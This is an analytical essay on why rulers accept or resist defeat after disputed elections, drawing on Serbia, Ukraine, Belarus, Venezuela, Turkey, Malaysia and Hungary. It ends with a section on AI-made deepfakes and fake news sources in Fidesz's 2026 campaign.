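Most people put up with a corrupt government because resisting it alone is dangerous and achieves little. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman may spend the night in a cell, and the next driver will still have to pay. Tucker argues in *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions* that a stolen election changes this. Everyone suffers the same abuse at once, so each person can expect others to protest, and a successful protest would put someone else in power.

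Large numbers also make protest safer. If the police can arrest 5,000 people in a day, they can arrest everyone in a crowd of 5,000 but only 1 percent of a crowd of 500,000. It therefore makes sense to go only if you think hundreds of thousands of others will.

*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) argues that rulers obey election results because defying them could set off a rebellion. People who are unhappy with a ruler can't easily tell how many others feel the same or when they would act. If the ruler cancels an election due on a known date, or blatantly rigs it, they have a shared signal to rebel. Subtle fraud weakens this threat, because people who are unsure whether the ruler cheated can't count on others to join a rebellion.

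Credible observers can reduce that uncertainty. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* reports that protests after elections are more likely, and last longer, when international observers have criticised the vote. This is probably partly because observers criticise the worst elections, which would have angered people anyway.

Tucker admits that even after fraud, people may leave the protesting to others, since one more person hardly matters once 100,000 are in the square. He also explains why people protest but not why they succeed. Bunce and Wolchik, in *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries*, list six elections in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus between 2001 and 2008 in which large protests followed a rigged vote but the incumbent or his chosen successor still won power.

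### What a beaten ruler has to weigh up

In the 2006 draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, Fearon sets out a simple version of an argument by the political scientist Adam Przeworski about when a party will accept elections. Let *p* be the party's chance of winning each election, *q* its chance of taking or keeping power permanently by force, and *α* the share of the country's wealth that a fight would destroy. The party does better by accepting elections if:

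*p* ≥ (1 − *α*) × *q*

If a fight would destroy 30 percent of the wealth and the ruler thinks he has a 90 percent chance of winning, he will prefer elections only if he expects to win at least 63 percent of them. If he thinks he has only a 40 percent chance of winning the fight, he needs to expect to win only 28 percent of elections.

Fearon thinks this fails to explain why countries use elections, because tossing a coin would share out power just as well. The idea is still useful for thinking about a ruler who has just lost, but it leaves out that he has to wait for the next election and may be imprisoned before then, which both make conceding less attractive. Milošević, for example, was facing a war-crimes indictment in The Hague.

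The ruler's chance of winning by force depends largely on whether his officers obey him. Officers have to guess whether he will survive, because they may face trial for firing on a crowd if he falls, or lose their jobs or freedom for refusing if he stays. Large protests give them more reason to refuse, because dispersing half a million people takes far more violence than dispersing 5,000, and because crowds that size suggest the ruler is going to lose.

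*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) uses a related model to explain why some rulers leave at once and others only after a protest. If the result makes it obvious how unpopular the ruler is, he knows that staying would bring out an enormous crowd, so he can leave before it gathers. If fraud has made the result hard to interpret, he may wait to see how many people protest.

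### Serbia, 2000

Milošević admitted that Vojislav Koštunica had won more votes but insisted on a runoff, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Push for break point in Belgrade*. Koštunica refused to take part, and the opposition called for strikes and blockades.

The most important strike was at the Kolubara coal mines south of Belgrade. The mines supplied a power station that produced half of Serbia's electricity, and the station's output had already halved, as IWPR's *Police Lines Crumble Before Miners* reported from the scene. The army's chief of staff, Nebojša Pavković, came in the early hours and asked the miners to go back to work, but they refused. On 4 October the police moved in. The miners telephoned people in nearby towns, who arrived in as many as 300 lorries, buses and cars. About 800 policemen with batons retreated. The rest of Serbia could now see that the police would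 back down if the crowd was large enough.

That same day the Constitutional Court annulled the election, which would have denied Koštunica his victory. On 5 October, more than half a million people came to Belgrade. Protesters broke through the barricades with a front-end loader and seized parliament and state television. DW reports that Milošević had ordered the police to shoot and the army to attack from the air, but generals and police officers refused.

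*Power and persuasion* (Binnendijk and Marovic, 2006) gives the most detailed account of why they refused. Marovic had been an activist in the youth movement Otpor, so he was describing his own side's success. The paper partly credits the mass arrests of Otpor activists before the election. The police detained about 300 of them at least five times each. Policemen who had heard that the activists were terrorists spent hours questioning peaceful students, and the students learned what the police were thinking.

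Zoran Djindjić, who led the largest opposition party, said that on the night before the march several police commanders told him they would not carry out their orders. He didn't fully believe them. The opposition had no such promise from the army. Marovic was a conscript by then, and he recalls that by the end of 5 October all the officers in his unit had disappeared and the soldiers were arguing about whether to take their weapons when they joined the protest.

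The mayor of Čačak, Velimir Ilić, brought about 1,000 armed men to Belgrade, many of them disaffected soldiers and policemen, according to USIP's *Whither the Bulldozer?* (2001). Ilić later said that he and others had carefully planned the seizure of parliament and state television, an account repeated in IWPR's *The Cacak Plot*. Detektor's *Mutiny in Serbia* (2021) reports that the most feared special police unit stayed out because its leader, Milorad Ulemek, had made a deal with the opposition. Bargaining and fear of Ilić's men probably mattered as much as Otpor's persuasion.

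It also mattered that people knew who had won. Pop-Eleches and Robertson observe in *Information, Elections, and Political Change* that important members of the regime began to defect only after the opposition had published its own count. On 6 October Milošević resigned, and the Constitutional Court, which had ruled against Koštunica two days earlier, declared him the winner.

### Ukraine, 2004

Ukraine's crisis lasted longer, and a court and parliament resolved it. On 22 November, the day after the fraudulent runoff, about 100,000 people gathered on Kyiv's Independence Square (the Maidan). By the end of the week, most estimates put the number of protesters in the city at close to a million.

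Earlier protests against President Kuchma had drawn 50,000 people at most and collapsed in 2001 after a violent clash with the police. The organisers concluded that the next protest had to be much bigger and strictly peaceful. In 2004 volunteers stood between the crowd and the police to prevent fights. Channel 5's live broadcasts also protected the tent camp at night, when the crowd was smallest, because viewers would see any attack.

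The opposition had also been trying to win over the army for almost two years. Volodymyr Antonets, a retired air force chief, had recruited other retired officers to talk to friends who were still serving. Mid-ranking officers informally agreed not to use force against protesters. Other opposition politicians kept telling police that Yanukovych would not win and that anyone who broke the law would have to answer for it. One of these politicians, Volodymyr Filenko, told Binnendijk that such talks achieved nothing until the crowds appeared.

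On the night of 28 November, more than 10,000 Interior Ministry troops outside Kyiv received live ammunition and orders to mobilise. Sympathisers in the special forces warned the opposition. The army's chief of staff threatened to place unarmed soldiers between the troops and the protesters. According to the opposition, Ihor Smeshko, the head of the intelligence service, phoned the interior minister and others to tell them to call the troops off. Western embassies also made calls. The troops never reached the Maidan. One Western diplomat at first thought that the embassies had prevented an attack, but decided the next morning that the army's call had been more important.

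Smeshko said he wanted to prevent bloodshed. Yulia Tymoshenko, Yushchenko's ally, thought the intelligence officers were just protecting themselves in case the opposition won. Both may be true, but the motive made little difference to the people on the square, because the ruler could not rely on the officers in either case.

The Supreme Court heard the opposition's complaint on live television. On 3 December it annulled the runoff and ordered a new one between the same two candidates. Kuchma had wanted an entirely new election, which would have let his side replace Yanukovych with a less tainted candidate.

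The new vote needed new rules, and Kuchma's supporters wanted something in return for passing them. On 8 December parliament passed a package that restricted absentee and home voting, which had made fraud easy, and would later move many of the president's powers to parliament. In Przeworski's terms, the weaker presidency reduced what Yushchenko's opponents stood to lose if he won. Tymoshenko opposed the deal because she thought the protesters could win without concessions. Yanukovych challenged the December result in court and lost, and Yushchenko took office on 23 January 2005.

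### Malaysia, 2018, and Istanbul, 2019

Najib Razak gave way in less than a day, but he said nothing in public on election night, and for some hours it was unclear what he would do. Anwar Ibrahim, who was still in custody, later said that Najib phoned him twice that night and that he advised Najib to concede. The next morning Najib accepted "the verdict of the people" but added that no single party had a majority, so the king would have to choose the prime minister. His claim about the majority was only technically true, because the authorities had never registered Pakatan Harapan as a coalition.

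Mahathir Mohamad expected to be sworn in as prime minister that afternoon, but the king first met the leaders of the four Pakatan parties. Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah, who led the one with the most seats, said the king offered her the post. She declined because the parties had agreed on Mahathir in January. Mahathir took the oath shortly before ten that night, and the palace denied that it had delayed him. Without the January agreement, Najib might have had time to tempt some of the winners to switch sides.

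On 6 May 2019, Turkey's Supreme Election Council voted seven to four to remove Ekrem İmamoğlu, who had been mayor of Istanbul for less than three weeks. Its written reasons listed 754 polling-station chairs who were not civil servants, although the law required them to be, and 108 stations with missing or unsigned tally sheets. These stations had many more votes than İmamoğlu's lead of 13,729, but the council did not show that the irregularities had changed the result. The same officials had counted the votes for district mayors and district councils, which voters had put in the same envelopes. President Erdoğan's party had won most of those contests, and the election council let the results stand.

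İmamoğlu won the rerun by about 806,000 votes, a margin too large to plausibly blame on technical faults. Binali Yıldırım conceded about two hours after the polls closed, and Erdoğan congratulated İmamoğlu the same evening. Erdoğan also had much less to lose than Milošević, because he was still president and his party kept its majority on the city council.

### Rulers who conceded at once

After the 1998 election in Slovakia, Mečiar had no majority and almost no potential partners, and within days he said goodbye to Slovaks on television by singing to them. In 2026 Orbán and Vučić both trailed by 14 points or more. The model of Little and colleagues would predict their quick concessions, since nobody in either country could doubt who had won.

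All three could also expect to stay in politics. When Serbia's new parliament first met on 17 November (Euronews' *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic vote ousted Vučić* (2026)), Vučić, no longer president, became leader of the largest opposition group. The students had 90 days to form a government, according to Južne vesti's *Srbija dobija novu vlast* (2026), and had still not done so in early December. With 103 of the 250 seats, Vučić has reason to think he could return to power.

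None of these three rulers tested whether the police and army would keep him in power, so we can't know whether they would have. Orbán had some reason to doubt it, because members of the Hungarian police and army had been taking allegations against his government to journalists before the vote.

### Belarus, 2020, and Venezuela, 2024

Alyaksandr Lukashenka of Belarus kept his strongest rivals off the ballot in 2020 but let Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya run, apparently because he did not take her seriously. Her husband, a jailed blogger, had planned to run himself. The official result of the 9 August election gave Lukashenka 80 percent of the vote and Tsikhanouskaya 10 percent.

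Volunteers collected photographs of tally sheets from about 1,300 of the country's roughly 5,800 polling stations. At those stations alone, Tsikhanouskaya had about 470,000 votes, or four-fifths of her official national total. The official result was therefore almost certainly false. The sheets could not show her true share, because the officials who released honest counts may have worked in places where she was unusually popular.

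The police detained nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them in custody. This made the protests larger. On 16 August perhaps 200,000 people marched in Minsk, and workers at several state factories went on strike. Some policemen filmed themselves throwing their uniforms away, but no senior commander or complete unit changed sides. The authorities had already forced Tsikhanouskaya to leave for Lithuania.

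On 27 August Vladimir Putin said he had set up a police reserve to send to Belarus if necessary. This gave any officer trying to guess the winner a strong reason to choose Lukashenka. The government dismissed strikers and arrested organisers, and the marches shrank during the autumn. Large crowds protected people only while they were together, and the police could go to their homes later.

Venezuela's opposition had much better proof. After the election of 28 July 2024, the electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner with about 52 percent of the vote, but it never published results by polling station. Venezuela's voting machines print tally sheets with codes that make them hard to forge, and party witnesses can take copies. The opposition leader María Corina Machado, whom the authorities had barred from running, had organised volunteers to collect and scan the sheets.

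Within days the opposition had put more than 80 percent of the tally sheets online. They showed 67 percent for its candidate, the retired diplomat Edmundo González, and 30 percent for Maduro. González would have won even if every vote on the missing sheets had gone to Maduro. The government called the sheets forgeries but did not publish its own.

Protests broke out even in poor neighbourhoods that had long supported the government. About 25 people died, and the government reported more than 2,000 arrests. González and Machado publicly asked soldiers and policemen to side with the voters, but the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, declared his loyalty to Maduro. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025.

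Venezuela's generals had more to fear from a new government than Ukraine's did, because many profited from state companies and some faced drug charges in the United States. Military counter-intelligence also watched officers closely and had imprisoned many for disloyalty. Machado offered guarantees to those who changed sides, but a general who gave up his power would have had no way to enforce them. Fearon likewise argues that a faction that controls the army may prefer to fight after losing, and that it may not believe promises of compensation.

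On 3 January 2026, American forces seized Maduro in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president with the army's support, so the winner of the 2024 election still did not take office.

### What made the difference?

| | Challenger's lead | Courts or election authorities | Soldiers and police | What the ruler's side did |
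|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia 2000 | At least 10 points | Annulled the vote, then reversed themselves | Refused to fire | Gave up after 12 days |
| Ukraine 2004 | About 8 points in the repeat runoff | Annulled the false result | Divided | Accepted a new vote |
| Istanbul, March 2019 | 0.2 points | Annulled the opposition's victory | Not tested | Forced a new vote |
| Istanbul, June 2019 | 9 points | Accepted the result | Not tested | Conceded that evening |
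| Hungary and Serbia 2026 | 14 to 15 points | Accepted the result | Not tested | Conceded that night |
| Belarus 2020 | Unknown | Confirmed the false result | Obeyed | Stayed |
| Venezuela 2024 | About 37 points on the published sheets | Confirmed the false result | Obeyed | Stayed until American forces seized him in 2026 |

A wide margin isn't enough to remove a ruler, since the opposition's widest known lead among these cases was in Venezuela, where Maduro stayed in power. The margin seems to matter more for whether a ruler tries to stay than for whether he succeeds. The best evidence is the two Istanbul votes, held twelve weeks apart with the same candidates, election council and president. The main difference was the size of the opposition's lead, and Erdoğan's party contested only the first result, when the lead was small.

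Courts mostly followed whoever was winning. Serbia's Constitutional Court reversed itself within two days, after the crowd had taken parliament. Ukraine's Supreme Court is the best counterexample, but it ruled after nearly two weeks of protest, by which time parliament had rejected the result and the army had taken a position. Its ruling still mattered, because it gave Kuchma's side a way to retreat without surrendering to a crowd.

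Western pressure is also a poor explanation of why some rulers gave up power and others didn't. Both Milošević and Maduro were under heavy sanctions and faced criminal charges abroad, but only Milošević gave way to the protests that followed his election. Such charges may even make a ruler hold on longer. Foreign support for the ruler may matter more. Putin's offer of support to Lukashenka reached the officers whose loyalty was in doubt, while nobody made a comparable offer to Milošević.

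Splits within the security forces fit the outcomes best. But this explanation is almost circular, since a ruler who keeps control of the army and police will nearly always survive. It is useful only if the splits can be predicted. They were partly predictable in Ukraine, where the army and the Interior Ministry were rivals and the opposition had friends in both the army and the intelligence service. Kuchma was also leaving office, so officers who defended Yanukovych would have been risking prison for someone who had never been president. In Serbia, Milošević dismissed the commander of a special police unit a week before the march, when some commanders were openly saying that they would not act against protesters.

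Even so, Djindjić did not know on the night of 4 October whether the police commanders would keep their word, although he had spoken to them himself. Milošević presumably did not know either, or he would not have given the order.

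## Did the victories last?

In all four countries where the opposition took over the national government, the beaten side was back in government within eight years. A beaten party in a democracy should be able to win again, so its return alone doesn't mean the opposition's victory failed. It matters more whether the party came back through a fair election and could lose the next one.

| Election | When the winners fell out | When the beaten side returned to government |
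|---|---|---|
| Slovakia 1998 | Governed, with some defections, until 2006 | July 2006, as a junior partner |
| Serbia 2000 | August 2001 | July 2008, as a junior partner |
| Ukraine 2004 | September 2005 | August 2006, with Yanukovych as prime minister |
| Malaysia 2018 | February 2020 | March 2020 |
| Istanbul 2019 | 2023 | Never lost national power |

Slovakia did best. Mikuláš Dzurinda's governments took it into NATO in March 2004 and the European Union that May. Mečiar's party joined Robert Fico's coalition in 2006 and lost all its seats in parliament in 2010. Fico later became the main worry. He resigned as prime minister in 2018, after the murder of a journalist who had investigated corruption set off mass protests. He returned in October 2023, and his new government abolished the special prosecutor's office for serious corruption and replaced the public broadcaster. Critics accuse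 him of protecting his allies, while Fico says both institutions were biased against his side. But his party lost power in 2010 and 2020, so Slovak governments can still be voted out.

Serbia's winners soon split. Zoran Djindjić's government sent Milošević to the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague in June 2001 over Koštunica's objections, and Koštunica's party left the government in August. In March 2003 a sniper killed Djindjić. A court later convicted Milorad Ulemek of organising the murder. Ulemek was the police commander who had made a deal with the opposition in October 2000. Aleksandar Vučić, once Milošević's information minister, came to power in 2012 through an election held under his opponents' government. Democracy weakened afterwards, as he became prime minister in 2014 and president in 2017 and owners friendly to him bought television channels.

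In Ukraine, Yanukovych won the presidency in February 2010 with 49.0 percent of the vote to Yulia Tymoshenko's 45.5, in an election that international observers praised. That October, the Constitutional Court restored the presidential powers that the December 2004 deal had removed. A year later, another court sentenced Tymoshenko to seven years in prison. Yanukovych fled the country in February 2014, after three months of protests and the shooting of dozens of protesters.

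### Why winning coalitions break up

The partners in these coalitions had agreed to remove a ruler, and once he was gone they had to decide how to govern. Yushchenko and Tymoshenko had never settled how many of Kuchma's privatisations to reverse. By September 2005 their camps were accusing each other of corruption, and Yushchenko dismissed Tymoshenko as prime minister.

In January 2018 Malaysia's opposition coalition agreed that Anwar Ibrahim would succeed Mahathir as prime minister, but it set no date, and two years later its members were arguing over when Mahathir should step down. In February 2020 most of Mahathir's party, Bersatu, left the coalition, along with a group of MPs from Anwar's party. Mahathir resigned, and on 1 March Bersatu's president, Muhyiddin Yassin, became prime minister with the support of UMNO and PAS, the parties that had opposed the coalition in 2018. Bersatu had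 roughly doubled its seats since the election by taking in defectors from UMNO, who had left because it lost and so had little reason to refuse to govern with it again.

Dzurinda's partners quarrelled too, but after defeating Mečiar they still shared the goal of joining the European Union and NATO. Both had passed over Slovakia in 1997, largely because of how Mečiar governed, and any party that brought down the new government would have put membership at risk. Levitsky and Way would credit Slovakia's close ties to the West. That explanation fits, but the ties probably also helped by giving the coalition work to do and a reason to finish it.

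### Will the winners of 2026 give up the tools they inherited?

A winner who dismantles the old ruler's tools for holding power gives up an advantage, and the next government might rebuild them. Malaysia's coalition had promised to repeal the Sedition Act, a colonial-era law that earlier governments had used against the coalition's members, but it didn't. Anwar became prime minister in 2022, and two years later prosecutors charged Muhyiddin under the act.

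Hungary is the most important test, because Péter Magyar has enough seats to amend the constitution without anyone else's consent. Many of Orbán's appointees are still in office and can block Magyar's reforms if he leaves them there. But if he uses his majority to remove them, he does what Orbán did, and a later government can do the same to his appointees.

Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Magyar has won praise for a cabinet of experts, and he campaigned on fighting corruption, repairing public services and recovering European funds. But he inherited an empty treasury, compromised institutions and officials who had served the old system for four terms. Benson, Herman and de Kergolay, writing from the political left in *Hungary After Orbán* (2026), want more than good government. They will count the change as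 a success only if no leader can capture the system again.

The record of other countries is discouraging. Scheppele cites a study of 102 attempts to reverse a turn towards autocracy between 1900 and 2023, nearly 70 percent of which ended in democracy. But a second group of scholars found that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered this way in the past thirty years began another decline within five years. Both findings can be true, because a decline can begin without destroying the democracy. Still, they suggest that the danger for Hungary may come around 2030, after the first enthusiasm has faded.

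A fairer electoral system would be a good early sign. Orbán's rules now favour Tisza, which gains nothing by changing them if it expects to stay the largest party, though it could be wrong about that, as Orbán presumably was.

Serbia's students may soon hold the presidency as well as a majority in parliament. Vučić, who could not seek a third term as president, resigned in September to run for prime minister, and the vote to replace him is on 27 December. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but Associated Press' *Serbia sets presidential election for December 27 after students won parliamentary vote* (2026) reports that Vučić used it to announce state decisions and even presided over government sessions. If the students' candidate wins, the new president's conduct will show whether the students want to return the office to its ceremonial role or only to replace Vučić.

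Their candidate is Radomir Saičić, a chemistry professor whom the election commission confirmed on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *Vucic's Serbian Progressive Party says not to participate in presidential election* (2026). The next day Vučić's party voted unanimously not to take part. Ana Brnabić, one of its leaders, said the conditions for an election did not exist. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Serb ex-leader Vucic's party to boycott presidential vote* (2026) thought the party was trying to avoid a second defeat. That seems more likely than Brnabić's explanation, since the party's own ministers still run the caretaker government. ODIHR plans to send 300 short-term observers, so there should be independent evidence about the conditions.

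Since the October vote, the authorities have detained many officials and policemen on suspicion of abusing their positions under Vučić, who calls the arrests "revolutionary terror". It will be easier to judge his claim once it is clear whether the charges hold up in court and whether prosecutors also pursue people close to the students. The number of arrests can't show whether he is right, because prosecutors who were no longer afraid would also make arrests if the corruption was real.

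### Istanbul: the challenger in prison

Ekrem İmamoğlu won a second term as mayor in March 2024, and his party, the CHP, beat President Erdoğan's party nationwide, with 37.8 percent of the vote to 35.5. The cases against İmamoğlu and the CHP then multiplied.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Akın Gürlek, a deputy justice minister, becomes Istanbul's chief prosecutor |
| 18 March 2025 | Istanbul University cancels İmamoğlu's degree, which a presidential candidate must have |
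| 19 March 2025 | Police detain him |
| 23 March 2025 | A court jails him on the day his party confirms him as its presidential candidate |
| 9 March 2026 | The mass corruption trial opens |
| 21 May 2026 | A court removes the CHP's leader, Özgür Özel |
| 24 July 2026 | Özel and 90 other members of parliament found the New Party |
| 18 November 2026 | A court gives İmamoğlu another prison sentence and political ban |

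The main trial has 407 defendants, most of whom worked for the city. Prosecutors accuse İmamoğlu of leading a criminal organisation that rigged tenders, took bribes and cost the public 160 billion lira (about $3.9 billion) over ten years, partly to fund his bid for the presidency. He denies it. In *Prosecution Follows Year-Long Political Crackdown* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls the case politically motivated and objects that most of the evidence comes from 15 secret witnesses and from defendants hoping for shorter sentences. İmamoğlu received the indictment and its annexes, some 80,000 pages, on six DVDs and could use a computer for two hours a week, so at a page a minute he would need almost 13 years to read them. In early November the court was still hearing witnesses, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Court to hear witnesses as 3rd hearing opens in Istanbul Municipality case*.

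The government says the courts are independent and the investigations concern corruption in CHP-run cities. Gürlek became justice minister in February 2026. In July, after the European Parliament's rapporteur on Turkey called him a political instrument, he replied that cases proceed according to the law and the evidence, and that nobody may "wag a finger" at Turkish courts, as Cumhuriyet's *İmamoğlu'nun davasını takip ediyordu* (2026) reports.

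Some facts favour the government's account. Courts have acquitted some CHP politicians, and in September 2024 they acquitted İmamoğlu in an earlier tender case. A city of 16 million people awards enormous contracts, and some of the allegations may be true. But that would not explain why prosecutors began investigating İmamoğlu's degree, which depended on a 1990 university transfer, the day after he applied to be his party's presidential candidate. The official who ran the investigations then joined the cabinet. Human Rights Watch also points out that Erdoğan publicly described İmamoğlu's supposed organisation as an octopus months before the indictment used the same image.

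The 18 November sentence came from a separate case, in which the court gave İmamoğlu and eight others two years and one month for offering inducements to delegates who elected Özel as CHP leader in 2023. They deny doing so. Courts had already banned İmamoğlu from politics in 2022 and 2025, and he is appealing both rulings, according to Reuters' *Turkish court hands new sentence and political ban to jailed Istanbul mayor* (2026). A court banned him again in September 2026 for insulting a former district mayor, although he had twice been acquitted in that case. Both 2026 rulings can also be appealed.

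Feti Yıldız, a leader of the nationalist party allied with Erdoğan, said the judges had no choice about the November ban because it follows automatically from the prison sentence (Son Dakika's *Feti Yıldız'dan İmamoğlu'nun siyasi yasağına ilişkin açıklama* (2026)). If he is right, one final conviction would be enough to ban İmamoğlu. If each of the four rulings had an even chance of surviving appeal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 94 percent. A final ban would also let the city council choose a new mayor (Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu handed jail term, political ban in insult case*). Even if İmamoğlu won every appeal, he would need his degree back before he could run for president.

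### A court changes the opposition's leader

The case against the CHP's leadership began inside the party. Some delegates and a former mayor of Hatay, Lütfü Savaş, complained that Özel's supporters had bought votes at the 2023 congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *Kılıçdaroğlu says no place for 'division' in CHP after court ruling*. A lower court dismissed the case in October 2025. In May 2026 an appeals court in Ankara annulled the congress and restored Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, who had lost the 2023 presidential election to Erdoğan, as party leader. Members barricaded themselves inside the headquarters for three days until the police removed them by force.

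Krzyżanowska (2026), in *Hostile takeover*, thinks the government wanted to paralyse the CHP and turn it into an opposition it could control. This is an inference, since nobody has published an order to that effect, but the choice of Kılıçdaroğlu makes it plausible. Changing the party's leader kept its name on the ballot and set its members against one another, whereas a ban would have made the whole party a victim.

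It worked only in part. Özel's New Party took 91 members of parliament and became the largest opposition group, leaving the CHP with 44, according to Bianet's *Turkey’s main opposition party officially splits as Özel declares New Party*. İmamoğlu joined the New Party from prison. But OSW's *Fragmented opposition* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear how many mayors and councillors would follow. If the CHP keeps even a few percent of the vote, the opposition could lose a close presidential election.

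Another prosecution targeted the practice of standing aside. In the 2024 local elections the pro-Kurdish DEM Party, the HDP's successor, fielded no candidates in some Istanbul districts, and some of its members ran for council seats on CHP lists. Prosecutors claimed that the outlawed Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) had arranged this cooperation. In January 2026 a court sentenced Ahmet Özer, a CHP district mayor elected that year, to more than six years in prison for belonging to a terrorist organisation. He denied any link and said he would appeal, according to Bianet's *Court deems local election alliance between Turkey’s main opposition, pro-Kurdish parties*. If the ruling stands, Kurdish and Turkish politicians will risk prison for the kind of cooperation that won Istanbul in 2019.

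### When an opposition nearly wins

Samet argues that a near-victory is especially dangerous, because the ruler has seen how close he came to losing and still has the power to prevent a repeat. His study covers every election from 1990 to 2022 in countries where the same leader or party had ruled for at least ten years. Of these 286 elections, 58 featured an opposition coalition and only 28 led to a change of government.

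The median opposition coalition won 36 percent of the vote, compared with 13 percent for the median opposition party running alone, according to *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre. Where the ruler stayed in power, moderately strong opposition results tended to precede some democratic progress. But as the opposition's share approached 50 percent, democracy declined sharply in the following years. The evidence that repression and fraud in particular increased was weaker, possibly because rulers have other methods, such as changing which seats are open to election.

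Cambodia is Samet's main example. Its two largest opposition parties merged in 2012 to form the Cambodian National Rescue Party. Prime Minister Hun Sen was so confident that he pardoned one of its leaders, Sam Rainsy, and let him return from exile. In 2013 the party won 44 percent of the vote to the ruling party's 49, alleged fraud and led large protests. Hun Sen first made concessions, including reforming the election commission, but by 2015 his bodyguards were beating opposition members of parliament in public. A survey that his government commissioned then found the opposition more popular than in 2013, and it did well in local elections in 2017. That year the authorities arrested the party's other leader, Kem Sokha, and dissolved the party. Hun Sen's party won every seat in 2018. CIVICUS Lens' *Cambodia’s election a blatant farce* recounts that Sokha later received a 27-year sentence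 for treason.

The study can't show that the coalitions themselves provoked the crackdowns. An opposition with close to half the vote would frighten a ruler whether it consisted of one party or six, and a ruler losing support might have become harsher anyway. Turkey best fits the first explanation. Kılıçdaroğlu's coalition came close to winning in 2023, but the wave of arrests began only after the CHP's local victories in 2024, when the coalition had already collapsed. In Cambodia too, the final crackdown followed local elections that showed the opposition was still growing.

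Samet doesn't conclude that oppositions should stay divided. They could hardly aim for a result strong enough to win concessions but too weak to alarm the ruler. But they need a plan for the months after a narrow defeat, when their leaders may be in more danger than before the vote.

### What rulers learned

Annulling the Istanbul election in 2019 only turned the government's narrow defeat into a heavy one. Prosecuting İmamoğlu years before the next presidential election gave voters no immediate chance to respond at the polls. It also avoided giving people the shared signal to protest that a stolen vote provides. His arrest did set off large protests, but the protesters had no false result to overturn and no obvious date by which the government had to give way.

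Other rulers restricted the kinds of evidence that had exposed their fraud. Before the 2025 regional elections, Venezuela's election council removed from its tally sheets the codes that had helped the opposition show that its copies were genuine. In Belarus, volunteers had used photographs to expose the false count of 2020, and in 2024 the authorities banned voters from photographing their ballots. Lukashenka had also underestimated Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya in 2020. He let no comparable challenger run in January 2025 and officially won 87 percent of the vote.

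A ruler needs cooperative judges to remove a challenger early, and in Hungary Orbán's side could not prosecute Magyar because the European Parliament protected him. Removing a challenger also shows voters whom the ruler fears. Polls have for years shown another possible candidate, Ankara's mayor Mansur Yavaş, ahead of Erdoğan, and Krzyżanowska reports that Yavaş now faces allegations of misusing public money.

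Turkey's next presidential election is due in 2028, and Erdoğan can run again only if parliament calls it early. Krzyżanowska thinks the pressure on the opposition is partly preparation for an early election, which would let Erdoğan choose the date after the courts have decided who can run against him.

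## How has AI affected such elections so far?

Viktor Orbán's side used many AI-made videos in Hungary's 2026 election campaign and still lost. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) reports that government actors in an EU country had never before produced deepfakes on such a scale. (A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of something that never happened.) Orbán's party, Fidesz, might have done even worse without the videos, so the defeat doesn't prove that they failed.

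### What Fidesz's side made

Many of the most-watched videos came from the National Resistance Movement (NEM), an organisation that campaigned for Fidesz without formally belonging to it. Demény and colleagues recorded how often Facebook users played them:

| Posted | What the video showed | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | A cartoon about Tisza's supposed policies | 28 million |
| 17 October | Péter Magyar muttering in a straitjacket | 7.4 million |
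| 31 October | Magyar and a former army chief taking a young man from his home to be a soldier | 10 million |
| November | Ukraine's president watching people who had downloaded Tisza's app | 10 million |
| 28 November | The president of the European Commission telling Magyar where to drive | 9.2 million |
| Before Christmas | A "Tisza Santa Claus" bringing a family harmful gifts | 17 million |
| 4 February 2026 | The Commission president phoning Magyar with orders | 5.5 million on two pages |
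| 18–19 February | Captors executing a Hungarian soldier while his daughter waits at home | 1.5 million on two pages |

Hungary has only 8.1 million registered voters, so these figures count many people more than once. Meta's ad library, which gives a better measure of the audience, shows that the Santa Claus video reached at least 1.9 million people. That is far below 17 million but equal to almost a quarter of the electorate.

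NEM and others paid to promote most of these videos, despite Meta's ban on political advertisements in the EU. Meta's filters often failed to recognise AI-made videos as political, especially if they told a fictional story or left out well-known politicians. In one cartoon, a fox warned the animals on the banks of the river Tisza about a property tax. The Santa Claus advertisements ran from 23 December to 1 January, and Meta classified them as political only after they had ended. When Meta removed an advertisement, the buyer could relaunch it at once and keep it running for a few more hours, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026).

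The most concentrated effort was in one district near Budapest, where the justice minister, Bence Tuzson, was the Fidesz candidate. Two anonymous Facebook pages, "Not Our War" and "Not Our Path", ran 473 advertisements there with AI-made scenes of war. Four of the videos got between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each in a district of about 76,000 voters.

Telex's *Fidesz's campaign levels up* (2025) reported that NEM was spending hundreds of millions of forints on advertising (100 million forints is roughly 250,000 euros). That total covers every kind of advertisement, so the cost of the AI videos is unclear. Making them probably cost little compared with paying Facebook to show them.

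Fidesz's side also used AI to fake sources. One TikTok account posted six reports in which an AI-made news anchor discussed Magyar's supposed anger problems, often with AI-made experts. The reports had 385,000 views by mid-March, according to NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sources. Telex journalists found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles, some with AI-made pictures, that liked Fidesz politicians' posts. Pro-government media circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included a tax on pets. A court ruled that claims about Tisza's austerity plans were false, but a tabloid repeating the programme's promises still went to every household, according to Krekó, Demény and colleagues in *Hungary's 2026 Election*. AI-written propaganda could therefore reach people who never went online.

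Fidesz did not always try to deceive. Orbán told his followers that AI had produced the video of the phone call. But his campaign chief, Balázs Orbán, posted a video in which Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts, using words that had come from other people associated with Tisza. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint.

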